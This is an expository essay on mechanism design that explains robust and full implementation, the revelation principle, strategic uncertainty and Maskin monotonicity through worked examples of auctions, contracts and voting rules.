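# Robust implementation and strategic uncertainty: when one good equilibrium does not guarantee good outcomes

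## Mechanisms, private information and beliefs

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules for reaching a collective result, such as those of an auction, an election or a contract. The people who follow these rules pursue their own ends and know things the rule-maker does not. In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) described the field as the "engineering" side of economics, because the theorist starts from the desired result and works back to an institution that would produce it. Implementation theory, the part of the field to which Maskin contributed most, studies when the results we should predict from a set of rules match those the designer wanted. The same rules often support several stable patterns of behaviour, some good and some bad, and which one emerges may depend on what the participants believe about one another. Robust implementation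 is the search for rules that work whatever those beliefs are.

### One stall, two traders

Suppose a town wants to lease a market stall to whichever of two traders values it more. If the town knew how much each trader valued the stall, it could simply hand it to the one with the higher value, as Maskin remarks of auctioneers in general. But the town does not know these values, and the traders have reasons to misreport them.

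The traders are the *agents*. An *outcome* specifies everything that happens, which here means who gets the stall and what each trader pays. Agent i's *payoff type*, θᵢ, is the agent's private information about preferences, which here is the stall's value to the trader in thousands of euros a year. A profile θ lists one type for each agent, and θ₋ᵢ lists the types of everyone except i. The utility uᵢ(a, θ) is what outcome a is worth to agent i when the types are θ. A trader's utility is value minus payment if they win the stall and zero if they lose.

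A *social choice function* f assigns to each profile of payoff types the outcome the designer wants. For example, the town may want the stall to go to the trader with the higher value, at a price equal to the lower value. If the first trader's value is 20 and the second's is 30, the second should get the stall and pay 20.

A *mechanism* consists of a set of messages Mᵢ for each agent i and a function g that turns every combination of messages into an outcome. The messages can be bids, votes, or a choice between "top" and "bottom". In a *direct mechanism*, each agent only reports a type, and the designer applies f to the reports. In a second-price auction for the stall, each trader submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins and pays the loser's bid. Each agent sends one message without seeing the others', so a strategy sᵢ specifies a message for every type agent i might have.

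So far each trader's value has depended only on that trader's own type, a case economists call *private values*. Values are *interdependent* when they also depend on other agents' information. For example, if each trader's type were an estimate of how many shoppers will pass the stall, either trader would revise their value for the lease after learning the other's estimate. *Robust virtual implementation* (Bergemann and Morris, 2009) uses a form in which the good is worth θᵢ + γ·(sum of the others' types) to agent i. Values are private when γ = 0, and the others' information matters more the further γ is from zero.

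### Four kinds of equilibrium

A mechanism and the agents' preferences define a game. Predicting its outcome requires an assumption about how the agents play, and the four standard assumptions differ in what an agent must know or guess about the others.

**Nash equilibrium** belongs to the case of complete information, where every agent knows every type. Messages m* form a Nash equilibrium at θ if

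uᵢ(g(m*), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m*₋ᵢ), θ) for every agent i and every message mᵢ.

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only their own message. If two traders value a stall at 20 and 30, truthful bids are an equilibrium of the second-price auction, but so are bids of 40 from the first trader and 0 from the second. The first trader then wins the stall and pays nothing, even though the second values it more. The second could win only by bidding above 40, and would then pay 40 for a stall worth 30 to them.

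**Bayesian equilibrium** covers agents who do not know the others' types but hold beliefs about them. Strategies s form one if

Eᵢ[uᵢ(g(s(θ)), θ) | θᵢ] ≥ Eᵢ[uᵢ(g(mᵢ, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ) | θᵢ] for every i, θᵢ and mᵢ,

where Eᵢ is the average under agent i's beliefs. Each type sends the message that does best on average, given those beliefs and the strategies the others follow. Change the payment rule so that the winner pays the winner's own bid (a first-price auction), and let each trader think every value from 0 to 100 equally likely for the rival. If the rival bids half of the rival's value, a bid of b up to 50 wins with probability b/50 and earns (θᵢ − b)·b/50 on average. That is largest at b = θᵢ/2, so bidding half is a best reply to bidding half. The result leans heavily on the beliefs. A trader with a value of 100 who felt sure that the rival's value lay below 40, and still expected the rival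 to bid half of it, would bid 20 and not 50.

**Dominant-strategy equilibrium** requires no guess at all:

uᵢ(g(sᵢ(θᵢ), m₋ᵢ), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θ) for every i, θ, mᵢ and m₋ᵢ.

In a dominant-strategy equilibrium, each agent's message is a best reply to anything the others might send. Truthful bidding has this property in the second-price auction with private values. A trader's bid determines whether the trader wins but not the price the trader would pay, and a truthful bid wins when that price is below the trader's value and loses when it is above.

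**Ex post equilibrium** lies between the last two:

uᵢ(g(s(θ)), θ) ≥ uᵢ(g(mᵢ, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)), θ) for every i, θ and mᵢ.

In an ex post equilibrium, no agent would want to send a different message even after learning everyone's type, provided the others keep to their strategies. The social choice function f is *ex post incentive compatible* when truthful reporting in the direct mechanism is an ex post equilibrium. An ex post equilibrium remains an equilibrium under any beliefs about types, because incentive inequalities that hold at every type profile also hold on average.

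The proviso about the others matters once values are interdependent. If γ = ½ and the winner pays one and a half times the loser's report, a trader who wins against an honest rival earns θᵢ + ½θⱼ − 1½θⱼ = θᵢ − θⱼ. This is positive only for the trader with the higher type, so honesty is a best reply to honesty at every profile. But suppose the types are 20 and 10, and the second trader reports 18. An honest first trader still wins, but pays 27 for a stall worth 25. Truth-telling is therefore an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. As Bergemann and Morris (2003) point out in *Robust Implementation*, the two requirements on f coincide when values are private, because if a rival's type does not enter my payoff, a rival of type 10 who reports 18 affects me in the same way as an honest rival of type 18.

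### The revelation principle

The number of conceivable mechanisms is unlimited, but a result from the 1970s makes the search for a good one manageable. The *revelation principle* states that a direct mechanism can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in some equilibrium, and can do so in an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007). Several researchers independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

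The proof is short. Take a mechanism with a Bayesian equilibrium s, and write f(θ) = g(s(θ)) for the outcomes it yields. In the direct mechanism for f, let everyone but agent i report truthfully while i, whose type is θᵢ, reports θᵢ′. The outcome is

f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ) = g(sᵢ(θᵢ′), s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ)).

Agent i could have had this outcome in the original mechanism by sending the message meant for type θᵢ′ while the others played s. Because s is an equilibrium, i does no better by sending that message than by sending sᵢ(θᵢ), so the false report does no better than the true one. The same argument proves the dominant-strategy and ex post versions.

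In the first-price auction, this construction produces a rule under which traders report their values, and the trader with the higher report wins and pays half of it. The designer now shades the bids for the traders, so the designer has to know how much they would have shaded, and therefore what they believe.

The proof requires each agent's equilibrium message to depend only on that agent's own type. Novikov (2026) stresses this condition in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, because when agents know one another's types and each message depends on the whole type profile, as Nash equilibrium allows, truthful reporting of one's own type may not be an equilibrium and needs a separate argument.

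The second limit, which matters more here, is that the argument carries only one chosen equilibrium from the old mechanism to the new. It does not show that all the equilibria of a truthful direct mechanism give the right outcome. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, but the auction still has the equilibrium with bids of 40 and 0, because the second trader loses nothing by bidding 0 against a bid of 40. Bad equilibria can also arise without contrived bids. *Popular information*, a lay account of the field on the Nobel Prize website, gives the example of double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit offers. These auctions tend to have many equilibria, some with hardly any trade.

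### Beliefs about beliefs

The first-price calculation took each trader's belief about the rival's value as given. But a trader's best bid depends on what the rival will bid, which depends on what the rival believes about the trader, and so on. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi found a compact way to handle this regress. He gave each agent a *type* tᵢ, which specifies a payoff type and a probability for each combination of the other agents' types. Because those types also include beliefs, tᵢ determines the agent's beliefs about others' beliefs at every level. A *type space* lists each agent's possible types, with the payoff type and belief attached to each.

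In the following example, the first trader always values the stall at 20 but may be hopeful or wary about the competition. The entries are probabilities.

| | Second trader's value is 10 | Second trader's value is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First trader hopeful (value 20) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| First trader wary (value 20) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A hopeful first trader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the rival's value is 10, while a wary one thinks the chance is 20 percent. A second trader whose value is 10 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the first trader is hopeful, which is a belief about a belief. The hopeful and wary traders have the same payoff type but different types, because their beliefs differ. Both can safely bid 20 in a second-price auction, but they may well bid differently in a first-price auction.

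Here all the beliefs come from one table by ordinary conditioning, so the type space has a *common prior*, a single distribution from which every agent derives a belief by conditioning on their private information. This assumption rules out some combinations of beliefs. Suppose that a second trader with a value of 10 were certain of facing a wary rival, while the hopeful first trader still assigned 80 percent probability to a value of 10. The first belief requires the top left cell to be zero and the second requires it to be positive, so no single table yields both.

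Much of the classical theory assumes a common prior and exactly one belief for each payoff type. The universal type space, constructed by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in 1985, is the opposite extreme. Under some technical conditions, it contains every type space without redundant types. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) treats it as the case in which a designer faces the greatest ambiguity about beliefs. The paper also recalls the textbook solution for a designer who does not know the prior but is sure that the agents share one. The designer asks each agent to report the prior, punishes everyone if the reports differ, and otherwise runs the mechanism that is best for the reported prior. But agents also escape punishment if they all report the same false prior.

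### Wilson's objection

A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A model with a small, fixed type space assumes that a great deal is common knowledge. The auction theorist Robert Wilson objected to this in 1987, and *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) quotes his objection as its starting point. Wilson accepted treating the rules of trade as common knowledge, since they presumably are, but not one agent's probability estimate of another's preferences. He thought progress would depend on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge" that useful analysis requires. This demand is now known as the *Wilson doctrine*.

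The complaint matters because some well-known results do not survive a change in beliefs. Myerson, and later Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, showed that when bidders' types are correlated, a seller can often take the entire gain from trade. The seller attaches side bets to the bidders' reports, so that a bidder's belief about the others reveals the bidder's own value. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that this depends on a one-to-one relation between beliefs and values; if two bidders can hold the same belief but different values, no bet can distinguish them. Revenue equivalence, the classical result that first-price and second-price auctions raise the same revenue on average, is also fragile. Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris found in 2006 that it fails when each bidder also sees a noisy signal of the rival's value, and that neither format always earns more in their model.

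Harsanyi's construction makes the objection precise, because assuming less common knowledge means allowing a larger type space. How much larger it should be is open to argument. *Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) relaxed the usual assumptions by allowing richer type spaces. Bergemann and Morris's later work on full implementation puts no restriction on beliefs at any level, which they call a "rather strong" reading of Wilson. A town that knows something about its traders may not need a mechanism that works for every possible belief.

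### Doubt about types and doubt about behaviour

An agent may be unsure of other agents' strategies as well as their types. In the first-price auction, each trader knew that the rival would bid half of their value but did not know what that value was. Bergemann and Morris give an example of the opposite case, where an agent knows the others' types but not their strategies.

Two agents each have two possible payoff types, and there are four outcomes, one for each type profile. The agents have identical interests, so at every profile both like the same outcome best, and the social choice function selects it. In the direct mechanism, the payoffs are the same whatever the true types are.

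| Payoff to each agent | Other tells the truth | Other misreports |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tells the truth | 3 | 0 |
| Agent misreports | 0 | 1 |

Truth-telling by both agents is an ex post equilibrium. Misreporting by both is also one, because an agent who alone switches to honesty lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. The agents' interests do not conflict, but even an agent who knew the other's type for certain would not know whether to expect an honest report. An agent who believes the other will be honest with probability p expects a payoff of 3p from telling the truth and 1 − p from misreporting, so truth-telling is better only if p is above one quarter.

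This doubt about what the others will do, beyond any doubt about their payoff types, is *strategic uncertainty*. A dominant strategy protects the agent who plays it against this uncertainty, but an ex post equilibrium strategy does not, which is how the honest trader came to pay 27 for a stall worth 25. Nash, Bayesian and ex post equilibrium all rule out strategic uncertainty by assuming that each agent responds to the strategies the others actually follow. Rationalizability, a different solution concept, makes the weaker assumption that agents only avoid messages no reasonable belief could justify.

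## Two meanings of success: some equilibrium or every equilibrium

The second-price auction and the game between two agents with identical interests each had a truthful equilibrium with the right outcome and another equilibrium with a wrong one. Whether such a mechanism succeeds depends on what the designer requires. We fix a mechanism with outcome function g, a type space, and a notion of equilibrium such as Bayesian equilibrium, and we write θ(t) for the payoff types in a type profile t.

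The mechanism *partially implements* f if it has an equilibrium s with g(s(t)) = f(θ(t)) for every t.

It *fully implements* f if it has at least one equilibrium, and every equilibrium s satisfies g(s(t)) = f(θ(t)) for every t.

The full test requires at least one equilibrium because a mechanism with none would otherwise pass automatically. The definition extends to designers who would accept any of several outcomes. For this case, *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) separates two demands. Existence means that each acceptable outcome arises in some equilibrium, and uniqueness means that no equilibrium yields an unacceptable one.

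Matthew Jackson uses this distinction to separate two literatures in *A Crash Course in Implementation Theory* (2001). In work called mechanism design, researchers usually look for one equilibrium with good properties and assume that the agents will play it, whereas in implementation theory they consider all the equilibria. The revelation principle concerns a single equilibrium, so it is useful in mechanism design but of little use in implementation theory.

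Separately, the designer may trust one description of what the agents believe, or may want a single mechanism that works on every type space. Combined with the choice between some equilibrium and every equilibrium, this gives four cases.

| | Some equilibrium gives f | Every equilibrium gives f |
|---|---|---|
| On one fixed type space | Partial implementation | Full implementation |
| On every type space | Robust partial implementation | Robust full implementation |

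Neither robustness nor full implementation implies the other. With private values, truthful bidding in the second-price auction is an equilibrium on every type space, so the auction achieves robust partial implementation, but it fails full implementation even on a single type space. For an example of full implementation without robustness, suppose the town offers the first trader the stall at a rent of 20 and wants the trader to accept. The stall is worth 30 to that trader if the street is busy and 10 if it is quiet, and only the second trader knows which. If the first trader thinks a busy street is 80 percent likely, the stall's expected value is 26 and the trader accepts in the only equilibrium, so the offer fully implements the town's goal. If the first trader thinks a busy street is only 20 percent likely, the expected value is 14 and the trader refuses, so the offer does not achieve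 even partial implementation.

### An auction, an inheritance and a contract

Two bidders in a second-price auction have values between 0 and 10 for the good. The first bids 10 whatever their value, and the second always bids 0. Like the bids of 40 and 0 for the stall, these bids form an equilibrium, whatever the two values are. When the first bidder's value is 2 and the second's is 9, the first wins and pays nothing. If the values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the bidder with the lower value wins half the time. The winner's average value falls from 6.67 under truthful bidding to 5, and the seller's average revenue falls from 3.33 to zero.

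The bidders' beliefs about each other's values make no difference to this equilibrium. Blume, Heidhues and colleagues (2006) show in *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction* that with three or more bidders and independent private values, every equilibrium of the auction is an ex post equilibrium, including the bad ones. Some of the bad ones are subtler than the pair of bids above. For example, one favoured bidder bids 6 whenever their value is below 6, the others bid zero whenever theirs is below 6, and everyone bids truthfully above that point. A favoured bidder with a value of 1 then beats a rival with a value of 5 and pays nothing. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many other mechanisms in which truth-telling is a dominant strategy also have several Nash equilibria, some with the wrong outcome.

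A reserve price, the minimum the winner must pay, is a simple fix for this particular auction. Blume and Heidhues (2004), in *All Equilibria of the Vickrey Auction*, prove that with three or more bidders any effective reserve price leaves only one equilibrium. With two bidders and a reserve of 1, there is still an equilibrium in which the first bids 10 whenever their value is at least 1, and the second bids exactly 1 whenever theirs is. If their values are 2 and 9, the first still wins, now at a price of 1. With a third bidder, this is no longer an equilibrium, because the second and third compete whenever the first stays out. The first might have to pay one of their higher bids, so overbidding is no longer safe.

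Jackson's unanimity mechanism shows how weak a requirement partial implementation can be. Each agent names an allocation, and if all name the same one, they get it. Suppose that otherwise they get nothing, and that three siblings use the mechanism to divide an inheritance of 90,000 euros, which a court wants split equally. It is an equilibrium for all three to name equal shares, since a sibling who names anything else gets nothing instead of 30,000 euros. But it is also an equilibrium for all three to name the division that gives everything to the eldest, because the younger two get nothing whether they agree or not. Even if each names a different division, they are in equilibrium, because no sibling can create unanimity alone. The mechanism partially implements equal shares, but it also partially implements every other division of the money, and its rules do not favor the one the court wants.

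In neither example did all the agents have a reason to prefer the bad equilibrium. In the contract studied by Demski and Sappington (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Multiple Agents*, they do. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, restates the model for a firm whose headquarters employs two risk-averse managers. Each manager knows privately whether their own production cost is low or high, and the two costs are positively correlated. Headquarters wants a larger output x_L from a low-cost manager and a smaller output x_H from a high-cost one. It would like to deter a low-cost manager from pleading high costs, and the colleague's output is useful evidence. Write t_HL for the pay of a manager who produces x_H while the colleague produces x_L, and t_HH for the pay when both produce x_H. The best contract among those with a truthful equilibrium has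 these features:

- pay for producing x_L does not depend on the colleague's output;
- pay for producing x_H does, with t_HL below t_HH;
- a low-cost manager who expects an honest colleague is exactly indifferent between x_L and x_H, because headquarters pays no more for honesty than it must.

Now suppose both managers produce x_H whatever their costs. Each is certain to receive t_HH, whereas with an honest colleague the pay would sometimes fall to t_HL. The low-cost manager was indifferent before and now strictly prefers x_H. The high-cost manager already preferred x_H and now earns more from it. So this is an equilibrium, and both managers are better off at either cost level. Headquarters is worse off, because it could have bought x_H from both managers with a flat offer below t_HH, and the original contract was at least as good for it as that offer.

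Glover also gives a numerical example, adapted from work by Dilip Mookherjee, in which the managers hide their effort instead of their costs. Working costs a manager 1 and shirking costs nothing. A manager earns a bonus of 10 if their own division succeeds and the other fails. The probability of this is 0.1 if both work or both shirk, 0.15 if only this manager works, and 0 if only this manager shirks. A manager's expected payoff is 10 times this probability, minus the cost of effort.

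| Manager's payoff | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Manager works | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manager shirks | 0 | 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both managers to work, and also for both to shirk, which gives each a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Headquarters pays the same average bonus in both equilibria, but the probability that both divisions succeed is 0.6 when the managers work and 0.4 when they shirk.

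Headquarters can solve this problem with a bonus of 20, which makes working at least as good as shirking whatever the colleague does, but doubles the average payment when both work. In their own model, Demski and Sappington use a cheaper remedy that makes honesty a dominant strategy for only one manager. The other manager's best reply is then to be honest too. This remedy still costs headquarters something when managers dislike risk.

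### The case for settling for one good equilibrium

Much work in applied mechanism design aims only for partial implementation. Defenders of this practice accept that bad equilibria exist but argue that agents will not play them. They say that truth-telling is focal, meaning that it stands out so clearly that people settle on it without having to talk, and that the designer can also recommend it. Once agents expect one another to tell the truth, none of them gains by deviating alone.

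How focal the good equilibrium must be depends on the mechanism. In the earlier game between two agents with identical interests, a modest tendency towards honesty would be enough. In Glover's table, working and shirking give an agent the same payoff if the colleague works, but shirking gives a higher payoff if the colleague shirks, so the slightest doubt about the colleague makes shirking the better choice. The low-cost manager in Demski and Sappington's contract is in the same position, because trimming incentives until truth-telling is only just a best reply removes any margin that would protect it against doubt.

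Truth also stands out only if the messages have meanings. A bidder in a first-price auction, for example, has no "true" bid. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) compared two versions of a mechanism in the laboratory that differed only in the wording of the messages. The bad equilibrium appeared 39 percentage points less often when "I am an expert" replaced the neutral "Option B". This gives some support to the premise that truth stands out, but the premise depends on wording and on people's dislike of lying, and the definition of partial implementation includes neither.

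A designer's recommendation does not rule out the other equilibria. If everyone hears the designer announce an equilibrium and expects the others to comply, complying is a best reply, but the same is true of any other equilibrium that someone else might announce. Two managers who share a corridor can suggest "plead high costs" to each other, and they need no contract to enforce it. A related assumption appears in information design, where the designer chooses what agents learn instead of the rules they play under. The obedience principle, the usual simplification there, lets the designer consider only recommendations that each agent is willing to follow if the others follow theirs. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, asks when this simplification is harmless in every environment. When agents have private information, it is harmless only for a designer who assumes that the best equilibrium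 will come about.

No agent gains by deviating alone from the good equilibrium, but the same is true of the bad one, so this gives them no reason to choose one over the other. Jackson builds on this point in replying to the defence, asking why agents would play the equilibrium that suits the designer when they all prefer another. They need no binding agreement to reach the equilibrium they prefer, only the shared expectation that the defence already assumes.

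One might answer that many bad equilibria rely on silly strategies. In the auction, bidding 10 for a good worth 2 never does better than bidding 2 and sometimes does worse. Blume and colleagues note that truthful bidding is the only equilibrium left once such dominated strategies are gone. Brown and colleagues' mechanism shows that this way out is not always open. Two workers are each a beginner or an expert, and each knows only their own level for sure. The employer asks for their levels and wants to pay experts more than beginners, to give the delicate task to an expert if there is one, and to split the work between equals. An expert enjoys variety, while for a beginner the higher salary exactly makes up for the strain of more delicate work. With the payoffs from the experiment, which go back to a 1985 paper by Rafael Repullo, a worker faces this:

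| Worker's payoff | Colleague reports "beginner" | Colleague reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner reports "beginner" | 2 | 4 |
| Beginner reports "expert" | 2 | 4 |
| Expert reports "beginner" | 1 | 0 |
| Expert reports "expert" | 2 | 4 |

Telling the truth is a dominant strategy for both types. But a beginner's report does not affect the beginner's own payoff, so claiming to be an expert is also a dominant strategy for beginners, and it raises the colleague's payoff from 2 to 4. If everyone claims to be an expert, everyone gets 4. If everyone is honest, two beginners paired together get 2 each, and an expert paired with a beginner also gets only 2. Ruling out dominated strategies therefore does not exclude the false claim.

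The employer cannot solve this problem with a better mechanism either. By Repullo's theorem, in the form Brown and colleagues give it, if values are private and a mechanism has an ex post equilibrium σ that yields the employer's rule, it also has another ex post equilibrium that yields the workers' favourite. In this second equilibrium, every worker sends the message that σ assigns to experts. This is a best reply for a real expert, because with private values σ prescribes a best reply to any message the colleague might send under σ. A beginner's prescribed message would lead to the outcome for one beginner and one expert, which is worth 4 to the beginner. The expert's message leads to the outcome for two experts, which is also worth 4, so it is a best reply too. The employer can add messages that stop the false claim from being dominant, as Brown and colleagues do by letting workers leave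 the question blank, but this second equilibrium remains.

The defence is persuasive when the agents themselves prefer the good equilibrium, as in the game with identical interests. It is weakest when a contract makes agents compete with one another to benefit the designer, because that is when they gain most from not competing.

### What the revelation principle takes for granted

A designer who is unsure which equilibrium will occur still needs a way to rank mechanisms. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, uses a function V that assigns a value to the set S of the designer's expected payoffs across all of a mechanism's equilibria. V(S) may be the largest payoff in S, the smallest, the midpoint of the two, or any other value that lies between these extremes and changes continuously with S. The revelation principle, read as advice to designers, is the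 claim that considering only truthful direct mechanisms never lowers the highest value a designer can reach.

Whitmeyer proves that this claim holds in every finite environment if and only if V(S) is always the largest payoff in S. The "if" part is the classical result, while the "only if" part is new and holds even when only environments with private values and independent types are considered. Whitmeyer calls the revelation principle "a principle of optimism" because a designer who gives any weight to worse equilibria will sometimes do better with an indirect mechanism.

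The proof rests on an example with two agents, each of type 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. In the direct mechanism each reports 0 or 1, and the outcome is simply the pair of reports. An agent's payoff is 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if one lies and the other does not. Let the designer receive 10 when both are truthful, 4 when both lie, and 1 when only one lies. (Whitmeyer works with general payoffs b and a, and sets the last one at (3a − b)/2.)

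The mechanism has an equilibrium in which both agents tell the truth and another in which both lie. In every other equilibrium, each agent is truthful half the time, and the designer's expected payoff is ¼·10 + ¼·4 + ½·1 = 4. Expected equilibrium payoffs are therefore either 10 or 4. An optimistic designer values the mechanism at 10, a pessimistic one at 4, and one who takes the midpoint at 7.

Now give each agent one more message, C. The agents' payoffs, with the agent's own message in the rows, become:

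| Agent's payoff | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C gives a higher payoff than lying in every column, so no agent lies. Once lying is ruled out, telling the truth yields 0 against either remaining message and sending C yields −½, so no agent sends C either. Adding C therefore makes truth the only equilibrium, even though no agent sends it, and the pessimist and the optimist both value the enlarged mechanism at 10.

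A direct mechanism cannot include it. To get 10 for certain, the designer must get the one right outcome at each of the four type profiles, and these outcomes all differ. Each agent's two types must therefore send different reports. This uses both available reports, so the mechanism is the original one, possibly with its labels swapped. Direct mechanisms that come close to 10 also keep an equilibrium that gives the designer about 4, because each agent strictly prefers to lie when the other lies, and a small change in the rules does not alter a strict preference.

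Glover had used a similar device to eliminate the bad equilibrium in Demski and Sappington's contract. Headquarters adds a third output level between x_H and x_L and sets its price so that a manager tempted by x_H finds the new level attractive only if that manager's cost is low. Choosing it therefore reveals a low cost. Two rounds of deleting strictly dominated strategies then leave only the intended behaviour, and headquarters can bring its cost as close as it likes to that of the original contract.

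How much a designer loses by no longer assuming that agents will play the best equilibrium depends on the setting. *Informational Puts* (2024) uses the term "multiplicity gap" for the difference between what a designer can secure when agents play the best equilibrium and when they play the worst, and finds that this gap typically exists in the static problems its literature studies. In some settings, the designer loses the entire benefit of asking for information. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) models a principal who commits fully to how they will use an agent's information, and shows that every mechanism has an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information. Even the mechanism with the best possible equilibrium therefore does no better than not asking the agent if the worst equilibrium is played.

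Uncertainty about beliefs further limits the revelation principle. In a second theorem, Whitmeyer considers a designer who knows only that the agents' common prior belongs to some set, while the agents know which prior is correct. If the set contains more than one prior and at least two agents have at least two types each, there are environments where truthful direct mechanisms do worse than other mechanisms, even if the designer assumes both the best equilibrium and the best prior. The same rules must make each type willing to report honestly under every prior, but a type may prefer honesty under one prior and lying under another. If agents report the prior along with their types, this problem disappears, though the designer must still assume the best equilibrium.

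All these environments limit the designer's use of payments. Whitmeyer shows that when payments are unrestricted and types are independent with private values, the designer can get as close as desired to any payoff they could hope for by using a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is the only equilibrium.

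## Monotonicity: what full implementation requires when beliefs are known

One extra message was enough to remove the bad equilibrium in Whitmeyer's example and in Glover's contract. For some social choice functions, though, no mechanism can do this, however many messages it has. Maskin showed that this is true of any function that violates a condition called monotonicity, when the agents know one another's preferences. Other researchers then extended the condition to settings where agents have private information and the designer knows their beliefs.

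### An outcome that loses its place

Suppose every agent knows the whole type profile θ, and only the designer does not. Partial implementation is then always possible with three or more agents. *Implementation Theory* (Palfrey, 1995) shows this with a simple mechanism in which each agent reports the entire profile. If all of them, or all but one, report the same profile, the designer applies f to it, and otherwise picks some fixed outcome. When everyone else tells the truth, one agent's lie doesn't change the outcome, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. But for the same reason, it is also a Nash equilibrium for everyone to report the same false profile.

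Full implementation asks for more. Since many voting rules allow ties, let a *social choice rule* F give a set F(θ) of acceptable outcomes, all of which, and no others, must arise in equilibrium at θ. The rule F is *Maskin monotonic* if, whenever a is in F(θ) but not in F(θ′), there are an agent i and an outcome b with

uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) and uᵢ(b, θ′) > uᵢ(a, θ′).

In words, an outcome can stop being acceptable only if some agent now prefers another outcome that they did not prefer before.

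Any rule that a mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium must satisfy this condition. To prove it, take a in F(θ) but not in F(θ′), and let m be an equilibrium at θ with g(m) = a. Because a is unacceptable at θ′, m cannot be an equilibrium there. Some agent i must therefore have a message that leads to an outcome b they prefer to a at θ′. But i could also send that message at θ, where m is an equilibrium, so i does not prefer b to a at θ. Agent i and outcome b therefore satisfy the two inequalities in the condition.

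Plurality voting, which selects every candidate with the most first-place votes, violates Maskin monotonicity. Suppose three voters rank candidates a, b and c, and the third voter then reverses their ranking of b and c.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, b, a |
| After | a, b, c | b, c, a | b, c, a |

Before the change, each candidate has one first place, so all three are acceptable. Afterwards b has two and is the only acceptable winner. But a has not fallen in any voter's ranking, since voter 3 ranks a last both times. If a mechanism has an equilibrium that elects a before the change, voter 3 must have had no message that would elect anyone else, because voter 3 likes a least and would have sent it. Voter 3 still has no such message after the change, and the other two voters have the same preferences as before, so the mechanism still has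 an equilibrium that elects a.

The town's rule for leasing the market stall fails too. When the traders' values are 20 and 30, the second trader should get the stall for 20. If the first trader's value is 10 instead, the price should be 10. But the lower value only makes the stall less attractive to the first trader, who wasn't getting it anyway, and the second trader's preferences don't change. So an equilibrium that sets the price at 20 for the first pair of values is still an equilibrium for the second pair. No mechanism can fully implement the town's rule in Nash equilibrium, even though truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction.

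How restrictive monotonicity is depends on how many outcomes the designer will accept and how widely preferences can vary. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) report in *Implementation Theory* that it always holds for the rule that accepts any outcome unless some other outcome is better for everyone. It also holds, with a small adjustment, for the rule that selects the allocations of a competitive market. By contrast, if voters may have any strict ranking and at least three candidates can win, a monotonic rule that always picks a single winner must be dictatorial.

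### Three rules and the equilibria they remove

Maskin also proved a partial converse, in a paper circulated from 1977 and published as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). With three or more agents, some mechanism fully implements F in Nash equilibrium if F is monotonic and satisfies *no veto power*. No veto power means that an outcome is acceptable whenever all agents, or all but one, rank it first. It holds automatically if no two agents share a favourite outcome, for example when each agent most wants all the money for themselves.

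The proof constructs a single mechanism, known as the canonical mechanism, that works for every such F. Each agent announces an outcome, a type profile and a whole number, and the designer applies three rules:

1. If everyone announces the same outcome a and the same profile θ, and a is in F(θ), the outcome is a.
2. If all but one agent do so, the remaining agent j may object by proposing another outcome. The designer grants it if j would like it no better than a according to the announced θ, and otherwise keeps a.
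3. In all other cases, the agent with the highest number gets the outcome they announced.

To see how the rules work, suppose three traders all know whether the stall is worth 30 or 10 to the first trader. The town wants to lease it to the first trader at a rent of 20 if it is worth 30, and to leave it empty if it is worth 10. The town also has a small prize fund it could hand out, so each trader's favourite outcome includes receiving the whole fund.

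Rule 2 eliminates equilibria in which everyone tells the same harmful lie. If the stall is worth 10 but all three announce 30, the first trader would have to take the lease and lose 10. That trader can object and ask for the stall to stay empty. The town grants the request because someone who valued the stall at 30 would give up a gain of 10 by making it. If the stall is worth 30 but all announce 10, the first trader can ask for the lease, and the town grants it because the lease would be a bad bargain at the announced value. Monotonicity guarantees that someone has such an objection whenever a unanimous lie leads to an unacceptable outcome. When everyone is honest, an objector can only obtain something they like no better than a, so the good equilibrium survives.

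That leaves equilibria in which the agents do not all agree. If one agent dissents, any of the others can trigger Rule 3 by dissenting too, and then win with a high enough number. In equilibrium, each of them must therefore already have their favourite outcome, which makes the outcome acceptable by no veto power. When Rule 3 already applies, every agent can win by naming a higher number, so the outcome must be everyone's favourite. No two traders in the example share a favourite, so neither kind of equilibrium exists.

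The third agent matters because, with only two agents, the designer cannot tell which one is the objector when they disagree. Rule 3 is an *integer game*, a device that Jackson and others have criticized. Maskin and Sjostrom use such mechanisms to establish which social choice rules a designer could implement at all, before anyone looks for a practical way to do it. They do not present the mechanisms as realistic.

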